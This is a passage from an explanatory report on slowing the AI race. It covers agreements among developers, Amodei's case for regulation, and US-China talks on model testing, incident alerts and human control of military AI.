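A developer avoids most of this risk if it decides on its own to slow down or admit evaluators. Sharing warnings about specific dangers is also fairly safe. The agreements that would do most to end a race, such as a common limit on training runs or a shared release date, carry the most risk. A government could impose the same limit on everyone without any agreement between competitors. Amodei prefers this because regulation would also cover companies that refuse to cooperate, and his November essay proposes principles for such a law. Critics reply that compliance costs would fall hardest on small companies, which have less money for lawyers and tests than Anthropic.

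### Talks between the United States and China

Neither government has shown much interest in a slower pace. Trump rejected the idea soon after Amodei published it. The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called it an attempt to hold back China's AI, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump said the United States opposed any "globalist regulation" and anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026).

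The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI safety. In September the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries that would meet by November, as Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The name is less dramatic than it sounds, since an executive order now directs American agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".

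Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said on 10 November that he expected the US and China to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. They had also agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, after Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a more general account, saying Xi had told Trump that the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

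These measures could make accidents less likely to turn into conflicts, and better tests could help developers in both countries. But they concern how the two countries test and use AI, so each could still train models as fast as it can. The United States is still restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which may slow Chinese developers but gives American ones no reason to slow down. The two governments still disagree about these restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

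An agreement on pace would need much more than an alert channel. Each government would have to know roughly how much compute the other's developers were using and what they were training, and let foreign inspectors learn the same about its own developers. Evaluators inside American companies could work out how to inspect developers without exposing trade secrets, which is one reason to start with Amodei's first step even if the third never happens.
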